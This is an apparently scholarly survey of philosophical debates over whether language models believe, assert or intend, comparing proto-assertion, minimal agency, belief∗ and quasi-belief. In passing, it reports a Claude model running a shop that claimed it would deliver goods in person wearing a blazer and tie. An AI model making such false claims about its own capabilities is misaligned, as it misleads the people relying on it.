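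In *How Beliefs are like Colors*, Curry (2021) distinguishes the beliefs we attribute to each other in everyday life from the inner states that cognitive scientists study. A barista, his customer and her three-year-old son all believe there is hot coffee in a mug. The barista has in mind a particular French roast at 196°F, while the boy calls any cup a mug and doesn't know there are different kinds of coffee. Their inner states differ a great deal, but all three have the same belief in the everyday sense. If Curry is right, scientists could learn everything about people's stored representations without settling what those people believe in the everyday sense.

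Hidden facts can still matter when we want to change what someone does. If Ben knows about the bridge and keeps failing to think of it, a note on the steering wheel should help. If Juliet has a separate belief that affects her grading, reminding her of her principles may do little, and grading essays without seeing the names might work better. This is a good reason to find out what people have stored, whether or not we define belief by it.

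### Believing without human psychology

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that a stored representation is a *belief* because it follows the laws psychologists discover about belief. By their account, people acquire beliefs automatically, feel bad when they meet evidence against what they believe, and change their beliefs in ways that relieve the feeling. Beliefs also get stronger over time, especially with repetition, and easier to retrieve with use.

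A machine could store a representation, reason from it and act on it without following any of the laws of human belief. If a language model's weights stay fixed, answering the same question in a million separate conversations won't make it any surer of the answer. It may also feel nothing when someone corrects it. If those laws define belief, such a machine has no beliefs, whatever representations researchers find inside it.

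That seems too strict. A woman who took correction calmly and never became surer of something just by repeating it would lack much of the human profile, but she would plainly have beliefs and manage them better than most of us do. So at least some of these laws seem to describe how people typically believe, rather than what belief requires. Curry also points out that a bat and an owl can both believe there is a mouse in the grass, although one finds it by echoes and the other by sight. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could treat their laws as laws of *human* belief and require only that a machine use its representations in reasoning and action roughly as we use ours. They would then need to say how similar the use must be.

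Ganapini, in *Belief's Minimal Rationality*, proposes a less demanding standard. She allows that a belief can resist evidence or fail to guide action, but thinks it counts as a belief because of how it responds once the believer detects something irrational. A lawyer can accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent while privately thinking he is guilty, and she doesn't need to reconcile the two. If she noticed that she *believed* both, she would be under pressure to give one up.

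We could try something similar with a machine by pointing out a contradiction in its answers and checking whether it then revises related answers and acts differently in later tasks. We would also have to raise some bad objections, because a machine that gives way to every objection may only be deferring to us.

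## The case that language models are in-between cases

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to book a flight to the capital of Australia, and it writes that the capital is Canberra and books a flight there. If a travel agent did this, we would say the agent believed Canberra was the capital and intended to book the flight. The assistant did the same things, but it may have no experiences, and it may not stick to its answer as a person would.

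Philosophers have proposed at least four terms for describing such a system without a plain yes or no: "proto-assertion", "minimal cognitive agent", "belief∗" and "quasi-belief". The terms make quite different claims, though they all sound like ways of saying "partly". Someone who speaks of quasi-belief, for example, is setting aside the question of whether the system has beliefs.

### Chatbots and toddlers

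In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) start by asking whether chatbots can *assert* things, meaning claim that something is so rather than just produce a sentence. They give three reasons to take the idea seriously.

Chatbots seem to have the function of informing people. A base model's function may be only to produce probable text, but developers train assistants to give true answers, and people keep using them because the answers are true often enough. Chatbots also seem to do different things with words, such as asking questions, giving warnings and telling stories. If a chatbot makes up a court case in a legal memo, we say it has hallucinated, but we don't mind if it makes one up in a short story. So we already treat some of its sentences as claims. Finally, chatbots do much of what we expect of people who have claimed something. They can defend the claim with reasons, avoid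 contradicting it in the next sentence, and take it back if someone shows it has no support.

Critics reply that chatbots lack several things that assertion requires. Chatbots may not understand words like "red" or "sad", which many of them learned only from text, and they may have no beliefs or intentions. They may also be unable to think about what their listeners believe. This matters on Paul Grice's influential account, in which a speaker who asserts something intends the listener to believe it partly because the listener recognises that intention. Finally, the norms of assertion may not apply to chatbots. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a speaker must be open to sanction, which means losing credibility must be bad for it, and they see little reason to think anything is bad for a chatbot.

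Williams and Bayne think both sides have a point, but they reject two existing compromises. One treats the chatbot as speaking for someone else, like a girl whose father sends her to the shop for flour. But nobody is responsible for most of a chatbot's answers in the way the father is responsible for the order. The other treats talking to a chatbot as make-believe, like a child's game in which a cardboard box is a fire engine. A chatbot would then differ from a calculator only in being a better prop, but Williams and Bayne think the difference is more substantial.

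Williams and Bayne draw their own answer from child development. Someone asks a toddler what she did today, and she says "zoo!" It isn't clear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She seems to be doing what her older brother does when he says so in a full sentence. But she may only half understand the word, she has a limited grasp of what her listener knows, and she doesn't care about her reputation for accuracy. Children develop this understanding and concern gradually. A child who can take a few unsteady steps is on the way to walking, and Williams and Bayne think the toddler is similarly on the way to asserting. They call her speech *proto-assertion* because it has only some features of assertion, or has them only in a limited form.

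Mitchell Green and Jan Michel hold that asserting, like promising or betting, isn't something one can do to a degree. If so, there was a moment when each of us first asserted something, even if nobody could have identified it. Their view seems more plausible for betting than for asserting, because casinos have rules about exactly when a gambler has placed a bet, and nobody has made such rules for assertions.

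Williams and Bayne think most objections to chatbot assertion show only that chatbots partly have the features assertion requires. A blind person can partly understand "red" from how it relates to other concepts, and many chatbots now process images and sound. In 2024, models reasoned unreliably about other minds, but children under three arguably can't reason reliably about them either, so proto-assertion shouldn't require that ability. Losing credibility isn't really bad for toddlers, but we still correct them and they learn from it.

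*Assertion and Belief* (2026) compares four sets of norms with language models' judgments about what a character, Robin, could say in various situations. Only one set, under which Robin may assert only what she believes, allowed her to say that a skywalk wasn't safe when her evidence suggested that it was. Nearly all the models treated this assertion as possible. This fits Williams and Bayne's suggestion that models have at least an implicit grasp of such norms, although a model could apply a norm to Robin without having any beliefs of its own to assert.

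### What the older debates contribute

Williams and Bayne respond to the objection that chatbots lack beliefs and intentions by suggesting that these attitudes may not be all or nothing. They ask whether animals and very young children have beliefs, whether delusions are beliefs, and whether self-deception is intentional. Many philosophers would say that these cases involve states that aren't quite beliefs or intentions but are importantly like them. Williams and Bayne cite Stich on animals, Schwitzgebel on in-between believing, and the chapter in which Bayne and Hattiangadi describe Bridget and Sharon. If such states exist, showing that chatbots don't fully believe anything doesn't show that they have nothing like beliefs.

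Williams and Bayne also cite early evidence that models have something like beliefs. Researchers have found patterns inside models that track whether a sentence is true, and others that can set off a task such as translation, somewhat as an intention might. Williams and Bayne's conclusion that chatbots "may turn out to be proto-believers" is more tentative than what they say about assertion.

The older debates support this view less than they appear to. Stich said in 1979 that our concept of belief doesn't settle what to call Fido's state, which is different from saying that the state is partly a belief. Ellen is in between about a rule of Spanish grammar, and Sharon perhaps about her parents, but each of them plainly believes thousands of other things, while a chatbot has no such stock of undisputed beliefs. Toddlers and animals are better comparisons, because the doubt about them also extends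 to most of what they might believe. But even these cases show only that a middle position is possible. Williams and Bayne accept that their verdict on current chatbots depends on evidence about those chatbots.

Hattiangadi takes the human cases seriously but doesn't draw the same conclusion about machines. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's sentences have no literal meaning, because meaning requires certain intentions that models can't plausibly have. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that chatbots' sentences do have meanings and can be true or false, while accepting that there are good reasons to think chatbots lack such intentions. If that is right, a chatbot can produce a true sentence about Canberra without intending anything, though whether it has asserted that sentence is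 still an open question.

Williams and Bayne compare chatbots with toddlers, but they don't claim that the two are just alike or that they fall short of assertion in the same ways. They suspect that toddlers are closer to full assertion. A chatbot can defend what it says about zoos at length, which no toddler can do, but a toddler can talk about a zoo from the experience of visiting one.

Williams and Bayne also don't claim that chatbots can do everything else that people do with words. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that a chatbot couldn't apologise even if it could assert, because apologising requires beliefs about oneself. A chatbot that writes "I'm sorry, I booked the wrong day" may only be echoing what people say about themselves. Williams and Bayne could accept this, or they could extend their approach to apologies, since toddlers also say sorry before they understand what it means.

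*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) raises a different doubt, about how much the label matters. Suppose a computer takes over an airport announcement from an employee, and we decide that the computer isn't really asserting anything. Even if we call the announcement a "quasi-assertion", it doesn't follow that passengers learn their gate number from it in a fundamentally different way.

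### Shevlin's minimal cognitive agents

People who report that they can't form mental images can still tell whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, which most people do by picturing the object turning. We say they do the task without mental imagery, not with an unusual kind of it, because our concept of mental imagery is partly about how someone does such things. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls such concepts "deep". Nausea is another, and he doesn't expect machines to have it.

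Shevlin thinks belief, desire and intention are "shallow" by comparison, because we usually apply them to stable patterns of behaviour. If a friend never eats meat and campaigns against animal farming, we say she believes that eating meat is wrong, without knowing anything about her brain. He sets aside whether models are conscious and whether their internal states are really about anything, but admits that his argument is incomplete without an answer to the second question.

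On a rival view, assistants only play roles, and we should treat their beliefs like those of a character in a novel. Shevlin thinks this explains some of what they say. For example, when Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop in its offices, the model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. But when an actor plays a part, the actor's own beliefs and intentions explain what the character does. If a model has no beliefs at all, we need another explanation for why treating it as if it had them predicts its behavior so well.

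Shevlin finds it plausible that base models, which drift from one voice to another, have copied patterns of human behaviour from their training text. He finds this less plausible for assistants that keep a steady character while they search the web, take in new information and work with other agents. He suggests that these assistants may be *minimal cognitive agents*, with genuine beliefs, desires and intentions "but perhaps little else". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly allows that models have beliefs and desires, if we understand these states in an undemanding way.

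The argument from role play isn't decisive, because developers also train assistants to keep a steady character and use tools. An opponent could say that this training has only improved the imitation. Shevlin would have to reply that a system that takes in information and acts on it so flexibly is doing what a believer does, regardless of how it came to do so.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would object that language models don't follow the laws of human belief. Shevlin agrees that they probably don't, but compares belief with vision. The light-sensitive cells in an insect's eye work differently from ours, so a theory of vertebrate vision will include details that a theory of vision in all animals must leave out. Shevlin suggests, without claiming to have shown it, that there may likewise be a broader kind of state that includes both human beliefs and some states of language models.

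Shevlin also suggests placing states on several scales instead of sorting them into beliefs and non-beliefs. The scales might include how well a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other information in reasoning, and how much feeling goes with it. Human beliefs vary in these ways. People's religious beliefs often matter deeply to them, while a belief about where they left their glasses comes and goes without much feeling. A model's state might be high on the reasoning scale and very low on feeling. He thinks the scales would also distinguish models from chess computers, whose "beliefs" are only about chess.

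None of this implies that a model half-believes anything. A minimal agent is minimal because it has few *kinds* of mental state. Its beliefs may differ from typical human ones on several scales and still be beliefs, unless belief requires a certain position on one of those scales. Shevlin writes of "beliefs or belief-like states" and doesn't say what position would be enough to count as belief. To say which of two systems was closer to believing, he would also have to decide how much each scale matters.

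### Schwitzgebel's belief with an asterisk

In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel also thinks a believer's inner workings don't matter in themselves. He imagines an alien whose insides are as different from ours as possible, but who recoils in horror from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, would never buy a pair except as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. It seems natural to say the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous.

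Unlike Shevlin, Schwitzgebel takes consciousness into account. His stereotypes include feelings, so a system with no experiences would be an in-between believer "at best", however well it behaved. A system with the right experiences could be a full believer. He expects researchers to disagree for a long time about which machines are conscious, so on his account they would also disagree about which machines fully believe anything.

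People will want to talk about what machines are likely to do, for example by asking whether a nursing robot knows that the pills are in the second drawer. For this purpose, Schwitzgebel introduces *belief∗*, which is belief without any commitment to consciousness. Roughly, a language model believes∗ that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it when it is relevant to something else, rarely denies it or claims not to know, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and keeps doing all this unless it is given contrary evidence.

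In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element was two places to the right of manganese. The model first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought the models of that time had no belief∗ about such matters, though they might believe∗ that Paris is the capital of France. Models have since become much more capable, so they may now believe∗ a good deal more. A model may also meet the conditions for belief∗ only roughly, which would make it an in-between case.

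Schwitzgebel, who proposed the term in 2023, predicts that people will stop pronouncing the asterisk. If someone moves the pills while the robot is out of the room, and it comes back and goes to the old drawer, we will naturally say it *thinks* the pills are still there. He expects that "believes" will eventually stop sounding like a figure of speech when applied to robots, and that asking whether they *really* believe will seem like quibbling. Shanahan makes a related point about current usage, that the word "belief" needs fewer caveats as the systems built around language models become more sophisticated.

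This prediction is about how people will use the word "believe". If it comes true, people will be right to say that robots "believe" things, but they will mean what Schwitzgebel calls belief∗, and the robots will be no closer to having what he now calls belief.

One of Schwitzgebel's own arguments makes this change hard to resist. Suppose Trina and Jordan act, think and feel alike about plaid dungarees, but their minds work very differently, so we say that Trina believes the dungarees are hideous and Jordan "schmelieves" it. Schwitzgebel thinks we would want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and that it would be more useful than the other two. But we could say the same about a person and an unconscious robot that behave alike. He answers that we care about what people feel as well as what they do. That is true of our friends, but feelings matter less when we only want to know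 who can find the pills. He admits that insisting on consciousness "might soon begin to look old-fashioned".

### Chalmers's quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers defines a *quasi-belief*: a system has a quasi-belief that something is so if we can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, and Chalmers leaves open whether they are right. He doesn't place models between believing and not believing. He says that the models we talk to are "at least" quasi-agents, so he allows that they may be more.

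Something quasi-believes a claim if we can interpret it as believing that claim, whether or not it really does. Sydney quasi-believes that there is beer in her fridge, and she also simply believes it. In Chalmers's example, we can interpret a robot vacuum cleaner with a map as believing that a flat has a certain layout, though it may have no mental states at all. We can therefore use the term before settling whether something really has beliefs, just as a curator can label a painting "signed Rembrandt" before the experts have agreed, because the label is true of both a genuine Rembrandt and a forgery with his signature. Quasi-belief differs from partial belief, which rules out both full belief and no belief at all.

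In his paper on interpretability, Chalmers also suggests an in-between answer, but only for questions on which a model's verdict changes with the wording of the prompt. He compares these with Schwitzgebel's in-between cases and suggests that the model may have beliefs only relative to a context. He sees no such problem with questions that the model answers consistently.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that quasi-belief is too easy to have. On Chalmers's definition, ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could quasi-desire to know more about its user. Congdon thinks we will eventually have to find out whether models have real beliefs. Chalmers can agree with both points, since he himself calls quasi-beliefs "cheap" and doesn't offer them as an answer to that question.

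Congdon also objects that a user can tell a model to act as a villain, and its quasi-beliefs will reverse at once. A description that one prompt can overturn isn't much use for prediction. Chalmers answers worries of this kind by saying that we need only a core of consistent behaviour to interpret, and that models may lack quasi-beliefs where they are too inconsistent. Playing a villain may also change what a model seems to want more than what it seems to believe about the world. For example, it may still treat Canberra as the capital of Australia.

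Other philosophers do want to answer the question. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that we can't efficiently predict a conversation without attributing beliefs to the character that the model plays. They say the character plausibly has beliefs if interpretationism is right. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretationism credits AI systems with too many mental states. Keeling and Street could agree completely with DeVita about a model's quasi-beliefs and still disagree about whether those count as beliefs.

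### The flight to Canberra

The table applies the four proposals to the assistant that named Canberra and booked the flight.

| Term | What to say about the assistant | What is in between |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-assertion | Its statement has some of the features of an assertion, and it may have a state somewhat like a belief | The statement, and perhaps the state |
| Minimal cognitive agent | It may really believe that Canberra is the capital and intend to book the flight, without feeling anything | Possibly nothing, though its beliefs differ from ours on several scales |
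| Belief∗ | It believes∗ that Canberra is the capital if it says so reliably and uses the fact in other tasks | Its belief, if it has no experiences; its belief∗, if its behaviour is patchy |
| Quasi-belief | It quasi-believes that Canberra is the capital and quasi-desires to book the flight | Nothing, because this leaves open whether it has the belief |

If researchers somehow established that the assistant had the right conscious experiences, Schwitzgebel would have to change his answer, because the assistant could then be a full believer. Williams and Bayne might count its statements as closer to full assertions, since losing credibility could now be bad for it. Its quasi-beliefs would stay the same.

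Suppose the assistant says that the capital is Canberra but books a flight to Melbourne. If every flight to Canberra was full, it has an excuse, like stingy Joe, and we needn't change much in how we describe it. Without such an excuse, Williams and Bayne could still call its statement a proto-assertion, because people also assert things and then fail to act on them. Schwitzgebel would count the booking against its having the belief∗, though one mistake might not matter much. Shevlin could say that its state guides action less well than a typical human belief does. If the assistant kept doing this, Chalmers might have to say that it has no quasi-belief about the capital, because no interpretation would make sense of both what it says and what it books.

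## The case that language models have beliefs and intentions without qualification

Several philosophers argue that we don't need a word like "quasi-belief" for AI systems, just as we wouldn't need one for a human travel agent who booked the flight to Canberra. Few of them claim to have proved this, and their reasons for caution are nearly as informative as their arguments.

### The party planner

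Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go through the leading theories of belief and desire and ask whether *language agents* like the residents of Smallville meet the conditions each theory sets. Their main example is the resident who planned the Valentine's Day party. They suggest that this agent believes something if its memory file contains an English sentence to that effect, and desires something if the file contains a sentence beginning "You desire that".

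Robert Stalnaker's version of dispositionalism defines belief and desire in terms of each other. You want something if you are disposed to do whatever would bring it about if your beliefs were true. You believe something if you are disposed to do whatever would get you what you want if that belief and your others were true. Inviting everyone and working their suggestions into the plan was a good way to bring about a successful party, given what the planner's file recorded about the town. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call such theories *narrow* dispositionalism because they include dispositions to behave and think but not to feel.

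Interpretationists should agree, since little would connect the planner's many conversations if it had no goal of holding a party. The goal also helps us predict what the planner says to each neighbour, which the code doesn't determine. This is a reply to the objection that the programmers can explain its behaviour from the code.

*Wide* dispositionalism also counts feelings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on Schwitzgebel's version, an agent with no experiences could be at most a borderline believer. On another wide theory, desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in its seeming true, so such an agent would have no desires.

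They reject these theories mainly because someone could want to do the right thing out of duty without taking pleasure in it, and because we could plausibly learn that visiting aliens had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious. They also say that Schwitzgebel hasn't shown that his account explains more than a narrow one that includes thinking. For example, Strawson's weather watchers never act, but they still draw conclusions about rain.

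Schwitzgebel could reply that we would credit the aliens with beliefs because we assumed they had feelings. That may be true, but it isn't obvious that we would stop if we found out they had no feelings. Whether we need a middle category for the planner depends on what belief is, so two people who knew everything about Smallville could still disagree about whether we need one.

For representationalism, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use Jerry Fodor's three conditions for beliefs and desires. These states must have a meaning we can check against the world, cause things, and roughly follow the generalisations of common-sense psychology. The sentences in the planner's file seem to meet all three conditions. Fodor thought that people think in an inborn language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that these agents' language of thought is English.

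This is the least convincing part of the argument. A shopping list also has a meaning and affects what someone buys, but only because the shopper can read it and wants to follow it. The planner's file likewise has its effects through the language model that reads it, so we still need to know whether the model understands anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the planner relies on its file for nearly everything it does, which is far more than anyone relies on a shopping list. That makes the file more like a memory, but it still needs a reader, unlike Fodor's inner sentences.

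They allow one further exception, *psychofunctionalism*, which defines belief by the role scientists find it plays in human psychology. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold a view of this kind. A language agent may work too differently from humans to have beliefs under this definition.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that a wide range of theories imply that language agents can have beliefs and desires, and they use this conclusion to argue that some AI systems may have wellbeing. But philosophers developed these theories mainly to describe people, in whom behaviour, inner representations and feelings usually go together. The theories may agree about the planner only because nobody had to decide before which of these features beliefs and desires require, so the number of theories that support the conclusion is less impressive.

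### Marion Starlight

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks language models are a cultural technology that passes on what people have written, like a library or a printing press. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view "bibliotechnism" and begin by defending it. If a loose page blows into a broken photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, because it comes from a word that an author wrote. New sentences can also get their meaning from what people have written. Nobody would say that a crude program that swaps names has beliefs, but it could turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful.

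They object that models seem able to invent names. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name, and give true facts about the person without revealing who it was. The model described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him that before, so the name can't have got its reference from the training text.

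The name might get its reference from someone's intentions. The maker of a precise thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures, including ones nobody has ever thought about, and a model's developers might intend something similar for its words. But Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer to Robespierre if the developers had built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, or if a random process, rather than a user, had produced the prompt. Readers' intentions are a more promising source, but a reader can also make sense of words that the wind has blown into the sand, and those words mean nothing.

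Saying that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre is simpler and helps us predict how it would answer further questions about Marion. An interpretationist should count this as evidence that the model had that intention. Lederman and Mahowald don't claim that interpretationism is true, but they say that anyone who gives it some chance should become more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

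To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Sydney gives interpretationism a 30 per cent chance of being true. Before hearing about Marion, she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that models have attitudes if interpretationism is true and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. Her overall credence that models have attitudes is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.19. If the example raises the 40 per cent to 80 per cent and changes nothing else, her overall credence rises to 0.31, so she still thinks that models probably have no attitudes.

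Lederman and Mahowald have a second example that would avoid the objection that the model was only swapping names, like the crude program. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and describes the picture using those names. There are no old names to swap, because the picture didn't exist before. They didn't test this systematically, and they assume for the sake of argument that models can do both tasks.

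A better objection is that GPT-4 may have been adding plausible details about a revolutionary without having chosen one. It also wrote that Marion was the author of a famous pamphlet defending the third estate, which sounds more like Emmanuel Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. People make mistakes about historical figures too, so this detail isn't conclusive. We could find out more by copying the conversation at several points and asking in each copy who Marion is. If the answer were always Robespierre, it would be much more natural to say that the model had meant him.

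Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think a model's sentences have no literal meaning, could deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald accept that one could say this about the invented names alone, but they consider it a drawback of a view if it denies that apparently meaningful text has a meaning. The beliefs, desires and intentions they have in mind needn't be sophisticated, since they also attribute them to rabbits and spiders.

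### Answers to the sceptics

Goldstein and Levinstein first argue that language models satisfy the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representing the world. For example, researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's activations. When they edited those activations, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board.

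Some sceptics say that a model trained only on text has no connection to the things its words are about. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model, so the model is connected to cats, though indirectly. Besides, a representation needn't be caused by what it represents. For example, a barometer indicates a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

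Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a clever octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns to imitate the islanders' messages, but Bender and Koller argue that when one of them describes a new catapult, it has no idea what a catapult is. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about the octopus, but they point out that it might infer what sort of world would produce such messages, much as scientists infer what they can't see. They also describe an experiment in which GPT-3, which had only processed text, was given examples matching shades of red to numerical colour codes and could then match shades of blue. Many newer models process images, so the objection wouldn't apply to them even if it worked against text-only models.

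It is easier to predict the next word of a physics textbook if you represent some physics. This is a reply to other sceptics, who call language models "stochastic parrots" because developers train them only to predict the next word. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes a similar point about belief, and treats whether AI systems have beliefs as largely a question for experiment. It also defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, a definition that Schwitzgebel would not accept and that makes it easier to conclude that AI systems have beliefs.

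The third objection is that models have merely memorised answers. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap round, like hours on a clock. At first it got every training example right but did badly on new ones. After much more training, it learned a general method that worked on both. The Othello model played just as well when researchers left out of its training all the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. These results show that such networks can go beyond memorising. But each network had only one narrow task, so the results don't show that a chatbot is doing more than reciting when it names the capital of France.

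Goldstein and Levinstein concede more in their reply to the philosopher Grace Helton, who argues that you can't believe something unless you can change your mind about it when you get strong evidence against it. A model's weights usually stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can still take in evidence during a conversation, so its activations might include beliefs, but they allow that what is stored in the weights might not count as belief. On that view, a model might believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia only while it is discussing Australia.

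Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models represent the world, but much less confident that models believe or want anything. To have beliefs and desires, models would also need stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for these inconclusive. They think the instability of models' answers may be the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires.

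They also say that some of their conditions come in degrees. There may be no fact about how closely a system must follow common-sense psychology to count as representing something, and even a robot vacuum cleaner satisfies some of the conditions a little. They think models satisfy them much more fully, but conditions that come in degrees still allow for the kind of in-between case that Schwitzgebel describes.

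They expect representationalists to have an easier time than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt this in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, arguing that trying to match a model's internal states to beliefs and desires is too fragile a method unless it is grounded in behaviour. The Othello experiment partly meets this standard, since the researchers edited the model's activations and then checked what it did.

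### Starting from the fact that it answers

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the boldest view, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent "on par with humans". They set consciousness aside and don't rely on any theory of belief. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, they say, you can observe that it understands the question and answers it. They argue that something that reliably answers questions about a subject knows things about it, and so has beliefs, because knowing something requires believing it. They also argue that answering is an action, and that acting requires intentions and goals.

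Cappelen and Dever answer the common objection that a language model is "just autocomplete" by pointing out that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed fibres, but it doesn't follow that it is *just* dyed fibres and has no value. They also say that we can recognise understanding without first knowing what it is. Biologists found frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog, and we find out whether someone speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to them.

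They offer this as evidence of belief, not as a definition of it. They accept that something could behave just as we do without having a mind. But if you find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, you will suspect him of murder, and the mere possibility that he is innocent shouldn't change that.

Their argument therefore depends on how reliably we recognise minds. They put our reliability well above 99 per cent, since we hardly ever mistake a person for an object or a refrigerator for a person. But those are easy cases, and a cashier who accepts thousands of genuine banknotes without a mistake may still be poor at spotting forgeries, because she hardly ever sees one. Chatbots are a harder case. Developers train them on vast amounts of human writing and reward them for good conversation, so we should expect a chatbot to *sound* as if it understands whether or not it does.

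Cappelen and Dever reply to a similar worry about the early chatbot ELIZA. They say ELIZA fooled people only briefly, if at all, whereas we have talked to modern chatbots for far longer without seeing through them. This is some evidence that modern chatbots aren't just imitating beliefs and intentions, but a better imitation would also take longer to see through.

The step from answering to knowing can be questioned too. We say that a search engine answered our question without supposing that it believes anything. Shanahan thinks it is natural to say that ChatGPT "knows" or "thinks" something, as a loose way of talking that helps us make sense of a conversation. Cappelen and Dever argue that this isn't loose talk, like saying it is noon at 11:55. They also think it is special pleading to use exams to find out what students know but refuse to draw similar conclusions from a chatbot's answers.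 But the two cases differ in a relevant way, because we already know that students have beliefs and use exams only to find out which ones.

Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, in-between answers may still be useful. Ellen is a full-blown cognitive agent, yet she is in between believing and not believing a rule of Spanish grammar. ChatGPT could likewise have thousands of ordinary beliefs and be in between about many other things.

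### Do the agents of 2026 make the case stronger?

In a 2026 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein added a discussion of agents that write software. Such an agent often writes a plan, follows it, and tries something else if the plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein call this "striking new evidence", because it is natural to explain such work by what the agent believes about the code and what it intends to do next. This is better evidence than one conversation about Marion Starlight, because an agent that is wrong about the code will usually fail its tests.

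They also give three reasons for caution. The first is that users set the agents' goals. This seems the weakest, because a builder who puts up a wall on someone else's instructions still intends to build it. The second is that each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, so the agent doesn't build up lasting beliefs. This is less of a problem for agents that keep notes in files and reread them, though we would then have to ask, as with the party planner, whether the notes are beliefs or only reminders.

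The third reason is more serious. The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that current training gives models only shallow tendencies, which depend heavily on the prompt. An agent's apparent goals may then be a patchwork produced by its training, its developers' instructions and the user's request. An agent could finish a week's work on a program even though it would have dropped its goal if someone had worded a message differently. We can't rule this out by looking at the finished program. We would need to interfere with the agent as it works and see whether it keeps its goal.

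In the new agents, the model makes many of the decisions that the surrounding program made for the party planner in Smallville, so its behaviour gives us more reason to credit *the model* with beliefs and intentions. But its beliefs are no longer stored in one file of English sentences. Some of what guides it is in its notes, and much of the rest is in weights and activations that nobody can simply read. The case for beliefs and intentions is therefore stronger on interpretationist and narrow dispositionalist views, while representationalists have more to find out. Wide dispositionalists have no new reason to think that an agent feels anything just because it works for longer.

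## The case that language models have neither

If you ask a language model who first walked on the Moon, it will probably answer "Neil Armstrong". If you ask where Frodo Baggins went after his quest, it will say "the Shire", and if you type "Twinkle twinkle", it will add "little star". The first answer is about a real event, the second is about an invented one, and the third continues a song. Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that these differences matter to us but not to the model, which in each case produces words that are likely to come next, given what people have written.

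### "It only predicts the next word"

In Shanahan's main example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. She then gets the same answer from BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model. Bob knows that Alice is asking and wants to tell her, and if she doubts him he can look at a map. BOT can do none of this. At most, it "knows" that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is". Shanahan says this is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. After all, you can know that "little" comes after "Twinkle twinkle", but it makes no sense to say you know *that twinkle twinkle little*.

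Shanahan doesn't think the extra training that produces an assistant changes much. He imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and half despises. A base model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with praise or an insult. If developers reward neutral answers, it will write "well-known politician" instead. According to Shanahan, we learn from this only which words the raters like, not what the model thinks of Frump.

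Connolly states the argument more generally in *Conversations with Chatbots*. We can explain how a chatbot produces its sentences without mentioning beliefs or intentions, so we have no more reason to attribute them to the chatbot than to an equation. Connolly admits in a footnote that this may beg the question against people who think that human minds are computational too.

*Deflating Deflationism* replies that such an argument has to show both that the explanation by prediction competes with the explanation by beliefs and that it is the better of the two. It is hard to show that they compete. Nerve cells and muscles could presumably explain Sydney's walk to the fridge, but few people would conclude that she didn't want a beer. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin makes the same point using the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of description. We can describe our sense of temperature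 by what it is for, by how it compares signals from warm and cold sensors, or by which nerves carry the signals, and all three descriptions can be true at once. Similarly, "it predicts the next word" describes the model's task but doesn't specify how the model does it.

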